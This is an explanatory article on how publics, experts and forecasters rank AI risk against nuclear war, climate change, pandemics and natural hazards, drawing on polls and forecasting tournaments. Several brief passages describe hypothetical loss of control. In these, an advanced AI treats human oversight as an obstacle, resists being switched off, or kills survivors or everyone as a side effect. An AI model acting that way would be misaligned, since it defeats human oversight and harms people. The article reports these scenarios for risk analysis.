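# Comparing AI risk with nuclear, climate and other existential risks: how societies rank and neglect catastrophic hazards

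## What are catastrophic and existential risks, and when is one neglected?

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does serious harm to humanity worldwide. Six hazards come up most often in the literature: nuclear war, extreme climate change, pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes (volcanoes capable of eruptions far larger than any in recorded history). The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) covers all six, along with ecological collapse and a few others. Some of these hazards might also end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, a possibility called existential risk.

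Scientists, governments and voters rank catastrophic hazards differently, and since at least 2002 scholars have complained that some of the most serious get too little attention. Judging that complaint requires knowing how much harm counts as a catastrophe and how much attention would have been enough.

### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe, extinction

Researchers have not agreed on how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, gives two thresholds from the literature: 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and the death of a tenth of the world's population. Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett cite a third, the death of a quarter of the population. With about 8 billion people alive, these thresholds range from 10 million to 2 billion deaths. The 1918 influenza, which killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population,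 meets only the lowest. Forecasting studies often use the 10% threshold and add a time limit of five years. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, call the numerical thresholds arbitrary. They find it more meaningful to ask whether an event overwhelms the resilience of the global human system, though that is much harder to ask about in a survey.

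The usual starting point for defining existential risk is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds Ord's definition essentially equivalent to a 2013 version of Bostrom's. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts the outcomes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. Extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which no humans, or almost none, survive.

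A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could be a global catastrophe without being an existential one. Bostrom used this example in 2002 and judged that such a war would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. Later modelling that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites put the possible deaths at more than 2 billion, enough to pass every threshold above. Bostrom's judgment would still hold if the survivors rebuilt.

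A permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction. Everyone might survive the takeover, and their descendants might live in misery for millennia. Greaves points out, however, that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* would be no cause for alarm if the species slowly evolved into another intelligent, sentient one. Her extinction-based definition therefore refers to the premature end of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

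However, "potential" is ambiguous. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing. The best possible future can still happen, so humanity has literally kept its potential, yet most of us would call the takeover a catastrophe. She proposes using expected value instead, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests a threshold of 90%, but allows that 50% would also be reasonable.

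These distinctions can change how risks rank. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war could kill billions but is unlikely to cause extinction directly. He describes loss of control over AI as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction. The same well-informed person may answer a poll about "catastrophe" differently from one about "extinction".

### How each hazard could become a global catastrophe

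Most deaths in a nuclear war might occur far from the explosions. In what researchers call nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sun for years, causing crops to fail. Xia and colleagues, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, though a rival team expects less soot and milder effects.

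A large asteroid impact would also starve people by darkening the sky with dust and soot. An object about ten kilometres across made the Chicxulub crater 66 million years ago, and its impact is the leading explanation for the extinction of the dinosaurs. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids wider than one kilometre, and Ord estimates a 1 in 120,000 chance that one of that size will hit Earth in the coming century.

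Supervolcanoes work in much the same way, through sulphur gases that form a haze that reflects sunlight. Scholars once thought that the Toba eruption, 74,000 years ago, nearly wiped out humanity, but newer evidence makes that unlikely. Estimates of how often an eruption of that size occurs range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million years.

Pandemics spread through contact between people and can be catastrophic without changing the climate. By one estimate, diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population, though ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural disease alone could cause human extinction. The greater worry is a pathogen that a state or small group has deliberately made more dangerous than any found in nature.

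Climate change kills through heat, drought, flood, famine and disease. Its worst cases depend on feedbacks that scientists understand poorly, such as methane from thawing permafrost. In one model, clouds break up at very high carbon dioxide levels and the planet warms another 8°C. Warming could also make other threats worse.

Advanced AI could cause harm through misuse or loss of human control. People might use it to wage more destructive wars or to speed up dangerous research in biology. Developers might also build a system that surpasses humans at planning but fail to give it human goals, and the system might then treat their oversight as an obstacle. Unlike the other five hazards, this last scenario has no historical example, even a small one, and many leading researchers think it highly unlikely.

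### The 2023 statement

In 2002, Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of extinction, a few entries below nuclear holocaust. Such comparisons stayed mostly among specialists for two decades. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, brought the comparison to a wider audience with its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...".

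*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a statement warning that AI poses a risk of extinction. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Some signatories had worked on older hazards, including the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed, nor had Meta's executives.

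Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed a different letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Altman did not sign that letter and complained that it lacked technical nuance, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had kept the new letter short so that people who disagreed about the dangers and remedies could all sign it.

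The statement's brevity helped it gain signatures but left it open to more than one reading. The signatories placed AI among the world's *priorities*, but they gave no probability and did not claim that the risks were equal in size. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and placed the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the same release, Hendrycks called for the level of effort that the world has put into reducing nuclear risk. One can accept any of these claims about priority, size or effort while rejecting the others. Still, the signatories had put a claim about ranking into words that any citizen could accept or dispute, and part of the public has disputed it.

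### Belief, priority and resources

Societies can likewise neglect a hazard at different levels. At the level of belief, people think the hazard is unlikely or have never considered it. Hendrycks had this in mind when he said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar" before COVID-19. At the level of priority, people accept that the hazard is likely enough to matter but rank other issues above it. At the level of resources, governments, companies and donors spend little money or effort on the hazard, whatever people believe about it.

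We can infer little about one level from evidence about the one before it. The center's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. If that figure is sound, disbelief is not the main obstacle in the United States, but those respondents might still rank AI below hospitals or wages. A hazard can also receive money without much public concern. For example, a space agency can map the large asteroids while most taxpayers never think about them. In 2002, Bostrom complained specifically about the lack of systematic research on existential risk. He suggested that the gravest risks came from technologies people had only begun to understand, that the subject was speculative and crossed disciplines, and that researchers perhaps avoided it because they dislike depressing topics.

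### Too little by what standard?

To say that a hazard gets too little of anything is to compare what it gets with what it ought to get. The most familiar standard is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose that one hazard has a 10% chance of killing 10 million people and another has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion:

| Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
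|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |

The extinction hazard is a hundred times less likely, but its expected loss is eight times as large. By this standard, a society that worried about each hazard in proportion to its likelihood would badly neglect the extinction hazard.

The table counts only people now alive. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that going from 99% of humanity dead to 100% is far worse than going from peace to 99% dead, since only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. Baum and Barrett object that he assumed the surviving 1% would soon rebuild. If they never did, the loss could come close to that of extinction. Baum and Barrett also compare saving one life for certain with a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing human extinction. Counting only people now alive, that chance would save 0.8 lives on average, so saving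 one life for certain is better. If we also count all future people, Parfit's reasoning favours trying to prevent extinction, but Baum and Barrett consider the question open because even a single death may have effects that last indefinitely.

How much weight to give future people is an ethical question that probability estimates cannot settle. Greaves notes that extinction looks enormously bad if we add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, but less clearly so on "person-affecting" views, which judge how bad an outcome is by its effects on particular people. ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises the case of critics who fear that talk of hypothetical future lives draws attention away from catastrophes that marginalised and indigenous peoples already suffer.

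The probabilities are an even weaker point. The order in the table reverses if the chance of extinction falls below 1 in 8,000, and experts disagree about new technologies by more than this margin. Ord puts the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen in the coming century at 1 in 30, while other specialists call it "extremely low". Averaging the estimates does not solve the problem, because the higher figure dominates the average. Someone who gives equal credence to 0.1% and 0.001% still gets about 4 million expected deaths, nearly all of them from the higher estimate. This can be read as a good reason for precaution or as a warning that a single alarming guess can dominate the calculation.

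Expected loss also doesn't measure whether anyone can reduce a risk. Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano, whereas a spacecraft might divert an asteroid that astronomers have spotted in time. A second standard, marginal return, measures how much risk the next unit of money or effort would remove. In Baum and Barrett's simple version, the return is the reduction in the probability of global catastrophe that an action would bring about, divided by the action's cost. If another $1 billion could cut the probability of one hazard from 10% to 9.99% or of another from 1% to 0.9%, spending it on the smaller hazard would give ten times the return, and a government that spent it on the larger one would be neglecting the better opportunity. As Baum and Barrett acknowledge, the formula treats all global catastrophes as equally severe, so it cannot by itself distinguish extinction from a disaster that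 humanity survives. Applying it to real budgets raises further difficulties, which are discussed with the spending figures.

Both of these standards are external to the people whose priorities are being judged. A third judges people by their own stated values. If a voter says that human extinction would be the worst possible outcome, thinks it has a 5% chance of happening this century, and believes that government action would help, then her indifference to it is neglect by her own standards. A voter with the same beliefs who cares mainly about the next ten years may not be neglecting anything. This standard avoids a dispute over ethics, but it relies heavily on surveys, in which people seldom have to reconcile their answers. A respondent may call extinction the worst possible outcome and then name inflation as the country's most pressing problem.

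## Which catastrophes does the public fear most?

When pollsters ask people to choose among catastrophes, respondents put nuclear war and climate change in the top two places, pandemics third, and AI below asteroids. But when asked about AI alone, nearly two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity. Much of the difference comes from how pollsters ask the question.

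### The hazards side by side

The most direct comparison comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks people to pick up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. In YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), which polled 1,101 US adult citizens in late September 2025, 51% picked nuclear war, 35% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 25% an asteroid or meteor. "Robots / artificial intelligence" ranked seventh with 12%, behind volcanoes and tsunamis (15%) and a religious apocalypse (14%).

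The survey is named after a rumour that the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven, would come on 23 September. Most of the other published questions were about the end of the world. Six weeks earlier, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had put the same question first in a series about AI. That time 16% ticked AI and 12% a religious apocalypse. The surrounding questions may have influenced people's answers, but with samples of this size chance alone could produce a four-point gap. The four leading hazards ranked in the same order in both surveys.

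In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) of the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Respondents wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand. The table compares their results with YouGov's. In the British column, the nuclear figure includes other weapons of mass destruction, and the asteroid figure includes solar flares and other cosmic events.

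| Hazard | YouGov, US, August 2025 | YouGov, US, September 2025 | Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 51% | 42% |
| Climate change | 34% | 35% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 26% | 37% |
| Asteroid | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| AI | 16% | 12% | 9% |

People in Britain seem to name climate change more often than nuclear war, but this depends on how their answers are grouped. Elsey and Moss separately counted people who mentioned war without mentioning nuclear weapons. When they merged this category with the one for nuclear war, 75% of people had named war or weapons of mass destruction, compared with 65% for climate change and other environmental problems combined.

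AI ranks much higher in a newer survey by Chapman University in California, which has polled Americans about their fears since 2014 and included AI for the first time in 2026. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), Americans fear what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they fear climate change. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* gives 51.9% for AI harming the political process, in third place, and 49.7% for AI hurting the economy. The margin of error is nearly four points, so the true order of the fears ranked third to tenth could be almost anything. World war came second, at 58%, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the same 1,221 interviews.

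The Chapman result does not overturn YouGov's, because Chapman's AI items were not about extinction. Someone can fear AI's effects on elections and wages without believing it could kill anyone. A survey designed around catastrophes can have a similar problem. RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers the six most discussed hazards, but its summary lists "severe pandemics" and "severe changes to Earth’s climate" alongside "harms from artificial intelligence", which is not limited to severe harms and could include losing a job.

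### Asking about AI alone

Three American polls from September 2026 asked about AI without asking people to compare it with other hazards. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it.

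The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower AI development just before people answered these questions, and Quinnipiac mentioned recent warnings about rogue AI agents in its release. About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought they were marketing. Some of the concern may therefore be a response to a few weeks of news, but even in quieter times, questions about AI alone have produced much higher figures for it than YouGov's list does.

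### Why the questions give such different pictures

YouGov's list lets people choose up to three causes of extinction, so the results don't distinguish someone who considers AI the fourth most likely cause from someone who finds the idea absurd. When people rate each hazard separately, they can say they are very concerned about all of them.

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens separately about each of nine possible causes of extinction. Two-thirds (66%) were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share were concerned about world war. Pandemics followed at 53%, climate change at 52% and AI at 46%. AI's figure was about three or four times its share of ticks in 2025, but it still ranked below nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The question format seems to change the percentages far more than the order.

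Answers about alien invasion support the same point. In 2023, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, but in both 2025 surveys only 2% ticked it. We know of no change in the threat over that time. If a quarter of people express concern about aliens when a pollster raises the subject, part of the concern about any hazard is probably just willingness to go along with the question.

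People's answers also depend on whether they choose from a list. When YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) offered Britons a list, 17% ticked AI. A year later, only 9% of Elsey and Moss's respondents wrote it down unprompted. Climate change rose from 38% with a list to 58% without one. Nearly all of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave three answers, whereas YouGov's ticked about two on average, so we would expect most hazards to score higher without a list, but AI scored about half as much. Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, which they call speculative. People may find extinction from AI plausible once someone suggests it but not think of it themselves, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly. The first would mean that people think of AI less often than answers from a list suggest, and the second that unprompted answers understate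 how many people believe in the risk.

Naming a cause can raise concern. In the April 2023 survey, before mentioning any particular cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. More were concerned about AI ending it (46%) or nuclear weapons ending it (66%). These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be concerned about it ending. YouGov describes this as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. In a separate survey, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, although the word covers both nuclear weapons and AI. A named threat gives people something to picture. This probably inflates the September 2026 figures for AI, but it would inflate the figure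 for any hazard that a pollster asked about alone. Quinnipiac's 73% does not show that Americans now fear AI more than nuclear war, because Quinnipiac did not ask the same question about nuclear war.

People can also think a catastrophe likely without being concerned about it. In the 2023 survey, 62% of Americans thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some believers may not see such an end as bad. In the Rapture survey, 9% of people said that thinking about the end of the world made them more excited than scared. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, since one person may say she is very concerned because she thinks extinction is probable, and another because she thinks even a 1% chance is far too high.

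YouGov asked people to tick the most likely causes of human extinction if humanity does die out. The answers rank the hazards but show almost nothing about how large people think each risk is, because someone can tick nuclear war while expecting humanity to last for millions of years. In the 2023 British survey, 55% ticked nuclear war, but only about one in ten people thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime.

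In polls about AI alone, the answer options can shift the result by tens of points, enough to make the public look either alarmed or dismissive. In a poll that the magazine The Argument ran in late May and early June 2026, 27% of registered voters said that human extinction because of AI was *likely*. In September, 63% of adults saw at least a *moderate risk* of AI destroying humanity, and 73% were at least *somewhat concerned* about a threat to human survival. More people accept milder statements, but news over the summer may also explain part of the increase, and the polls cannot separate the two effects. None of the three questions measured what probability people had in mind. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in an earlier survey to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was around 15%, but the most common was about 1%.

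Polls that make people choose between two risks can understate concern about the one they rank second. Most respondents to a CBS News poll worried about AI acting on its own. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Loss of control may still worry a majority, many of whom think misuse is worse.

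Pollsters also define catastrophe differently. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, from an older American survey, described a global risk as something that could have "a significant negative impact for at least 10 percent of the world's population". COVID-19 would easily have met that description, though it came nowhere near ending humanity.

Some wording changes make little difference, however. YouGov's first poll on AI and extinction, which surveyed 20,810 people in April 2023, drew criticism because earlier questions had mentioned AI overtaking human intelligence and "profound risks to society". For its survey of nine causes, YouGov removed or moved those questions and first asked people whether they thought extinction by AI was possible at all. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov also tried three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in AI development, one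 of which included the critics' arguments, and support stayed between 57% and 61%. A leading preamble therefore doesn't necessarily invalidate a poll. The larger differences come from asking people to choose, naming a cause, or changing which answers count as a yes.

### What counts as a trend

The 12% who ticked AI in September 2025 and Quinnipiac's 73% a year later measure different things, so they cannot show whether fear of AI changed. To see a trend, we need answers to the same question at different dates.

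YouGov has polled Americans several times on how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause, 46% were at least somewhat concerned. That share had fallen to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, but YouGov found it rising again during 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%. The increase since 2023 therefore looks real but uneven, and far smaller than a comparison between polls would suggest.

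Comparing groups across different questions is also risky. In 2023, 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. In Chapman's 2026 survey, 46% of weekly users were afraid of AI harming the political process, against 55% of people who never used it. These results don't show that users had grown comfortable with the technology, because the questions covered different fears and regular users in 2026 were probably a much broader group.

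Answers to related questions can also cast doubt on a poll's headline result. Android Central (2025) describes an October 2025 survey of 1,770 Americans under a headline saying that most expect AI to destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61% called it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. The two beliefs are compatible, since people could do enormous damage with an AI less intelligent than themselves. But a respondent who accepts both may simply be agreeing with each statement as it comes, so some answers of "likely" may not reflect a settled view.

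### How events move the ranking

YouGov has asked its three-tick question in Britain since 2016, so we can see how a large event affects the ranking. The first column below comes from YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most*.

| Hazard | 2016 | January 2022 | After the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 61% | 55% |
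| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 41% | 38% |
| Pandemic | 27% | 30% | little changed | 29% |

In January 2022, YouGov (2022) surveyed 1,747 British adults and found that nearly equal shares ticked nuclear war and climate change. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, which renewed questions about a Russian nuclear threat. When YouGov repeated the survey, the share who ticked nuclear war had risen by 18 points, while the share for every other cause had barely changed. Support for government contingency plans against nuclear war rose by eight points to 87%, but support for the other plans did not rise.

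The British reaction may have been rational, since a nuclear power had started a large war in Europe and nuclear war may well have become more likely. We cannot tell from the survey whether the 18-point rise was an overreaction or whether 43% had been too low beforehand.

The change also outlasted the first shock. Nuclear war stood at 55% in 2023, and London CND's *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction* reports two-thirds for January 2025. London CND campaigns for nuclear disarmament and has an interest in the result, but YouGov conducted the poll, and Field (2025) lists it in *Likelihood of various human extinction events* with a sample of 2,225 adults.

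COVID-19 had no comparable effect. YouGov found that 27% of Britons selected a pandemic in 2016 and 30% in 2022, a difference within the margin of error. Yet support for contingency plans against a pandemic rose by 11 points, to 84%. People may have learned from COVID-19 that pandemics happen and governments should prepare for them, but also that humanity survives them.

Concern about AI rose without any disaster. Only 5% of Britons chose AI from the list of causes in 2016 and 7% in February 2022, but 17% did in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. AI was the only cause on the list to gain support over those 15 months. Support for contingency plans against AI rose by 20 points in about the same period, to 64%, level with volcanoes and tsunamis but well behind nuclear war at 88%. COVID-19, by contrast, killed millions but barely changed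 the ranking. These results fit the idea that people respond more to news about whether a hazard *could* end humanity than to the number of people it has already killed, though three cases cannot establish it.

Recent fears of war also follow the news. World war rose from sixth place in Chapman's survey in 2025 to second in 2026. Christopher Bader, a sociologist who helps run the survey, links the rise to the Middle East and the conflict with Iran, Gazzetta reports. In Britain, 53% of people in March 2026 thought a world war was likely within five to ten years, up 12 points from a year earlier, according to UnHerd (2026). A ranking from any one month may therefore depend a good deal on recent events.

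### Belief without priority

Even people who expect a catastrophe may not want politicians to prioritize it. The clearest evidence comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

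More than nine in ten of the voters who expected extinction therefore gave priority to something else. Subtraction also suggests, allowing for rounding, that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, so most of those who gave AI priority must have had another reason. They may care about jobs or think that even an unlikely extinction deserves attention.

The figures don't show that these voters "don't care". Respondents could give only two answers, so a voter who ranks AI third looks the same as one who never thinks about it. The reported figure also doesn't specify when the extinction would happen, and someone who expects it in 300 years has little reason to put it ahead of her rent. She may also doubt that any government could prevent it. Some of the 27% may hold the belief so loosely that it doesn't affect their other views, as the high figures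 for alien invasion suggest. The poll therefore doesn't show how many of the 25% are neglecting AI by their own standards.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs attribute the gap to a lack of experience, arguing that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. They note that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. This fits their explanation, but it concerns jobs, and nobody can have experienced extinction. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would get the public's attention. In Britain, demand for pandemic planning rose after COVID-19 had arrived, which gives his view some support.

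Climate change shows a milder form of the same gap. Britons rank it among the two most likely causes of human extinction, but more of them consider several everyday problems important to the country now. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics asked adults in Britain which issues were important to the country and let them name as many as they liked. ONS (2026) reports that 88% named the cost of living, 78% the National Health Service, and 53% climate change and the environment, which also ranked below crime, immigration and employment.

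Far more Americans support AI precautions than name AI as a top issue. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails. Survey respondents can support a safety rule without giving up another issue, but naming AI as a top issue means leaving out inflation or health care. The polls were also taken three months apart, with a lot of news in between, so the 6% who named AI may have grown since June. If it has not, a politician who supports AI safety rules can expect most voters to approve but very few to base their vote on it.

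## How do experts and forecasters rank the risks?

AI experts rank AI much higher among catastrophic risks than the public does. In mid-2026, the median expert in a large panel attributed about two-thirds of this century's global catastrophic risk to AI if the technology advances rapidly, and about 30% if it advances slowly. In 2022, superforecasters, people whose short-term predictions have proved unusually accurate, thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction.

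### The 2026 expert panel

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys. The panel had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the main results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

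It asked how likely a global catastrophe was, using the common threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. One version of the question covered any cause, and another covered only catastrophes that AI directly causes. The published medians apply to two imagined worlds. In the slow world, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid world it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

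| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 in the rapid world. Subtracting the 10% for AI leaves about 5% for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. In the slow world, AI's 2% is roughly 30% of the total, so the total should be near 7%, which again leaves about 5%. This arithmetic is rough because the median answers to two questions may come from different people, but it suggests that AI's place in the experts' ranking depends mainly on how fast they expect AI to advance, since their estimate for the other hazards is about the same in both worlds.

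For the typical expert, AI must outrank every other single hazard in the rapid world, but in the slow world nuclear war alone could account for more than AI's 2%. The published results don't show whether it does, because they don't break down the other hazards.

They also don't show how much weight to give each world. In an earlier wave, the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the best match for reality, but reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. It corrected its report after critics pointed out the difference, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Anyone who wants a single figure between 2% and 10% has to supply their own view of how fast AI will advance.

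Respondents also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others saw the main non-AI routes as large threats in their own right. If a faulty AI warning system led a president to launch nuclear missiles, the two groups might well attribute the deaths to different hazards.

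Forecasts are much higher for less severe events. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The public gave only 35%, so ordinary people are not always the most alarmed group. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The paper defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (with or without deaths), or intangible harm on a civilisational scale. LEAP's forecast of 1% or less by 2030 is for an event with about 800 times as many deaths, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

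### Nuclear war against AI in the 2022 tournament

For a comparison of separate hazards, we have to go back to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar swaps these two numbers in a post she wrote with the institute, but her own table counts forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.

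In four stages, the participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasoning, but they couldn't reward correct long-range forecasts in the usual way, because no one would be alive to receive a prize if humanity went extinct. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicts what the other experts and superforecasters will forecast and scores higher if those predictions are accurate.

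The threshold for a catastrophe was the same as LEAP's, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, domain experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | 0.0018% | – |
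| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | – |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

"Domain experts" are AI specialists in the AI row and nuclear specialists in the nuclear row. The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey conducted after the tournament, because the funders worried that open discussion would spread dangerous information. Hadshar's comparison has no row for climate change.

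Superforecasters estimated that nuclear war is almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing each extinction estimate by the matching catastrophe estimate gives the implied chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is about 2% for nuclear war and about 18% for AI.

Forecasters who were optimistic about human survival after a nuclear war mostly cited geography. A war between great powers would probably strike the Northern Hemisphere hardest, and few commanders would target the Arctic tundra or an isolated Pacific island. Forecasters disagreed about nuclear winter, which could harm people far from the bombing. Even so, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear war was below one in a thousand.

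Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI ranks first as an extinction risk because, unlike the other hazards, it could go after the survivors. Many participants doubted this. They pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, and argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt people who could not switch it off. Others replied that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect, for example by changing the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. AI's first place therefore depends on a small chance that one of these disputed scenarios is right.

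Domain experts' estimates were higher for AI than for nuclear risk at both thresholds, at 12% against 8% for catastrophe and 3% against 0.55% for extinction. However, the AI estimates came from 30 AI specialists and the nuclear estimates from 13 nuclear specialists, so each group was judging the hazard it had chosen to study. This seems to matter little for the nuclear catastrophe estimate, because experts from other fields also gave 8%.

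### What the time horizon changes

The tournament's order also depends on the date. These are the median forecasts of catastrophe for the two leading hazards:

| Forecasters | Hazard | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Nuclear war | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Superforecasters | AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Domain experts | Nuclear war | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Domain experts | AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

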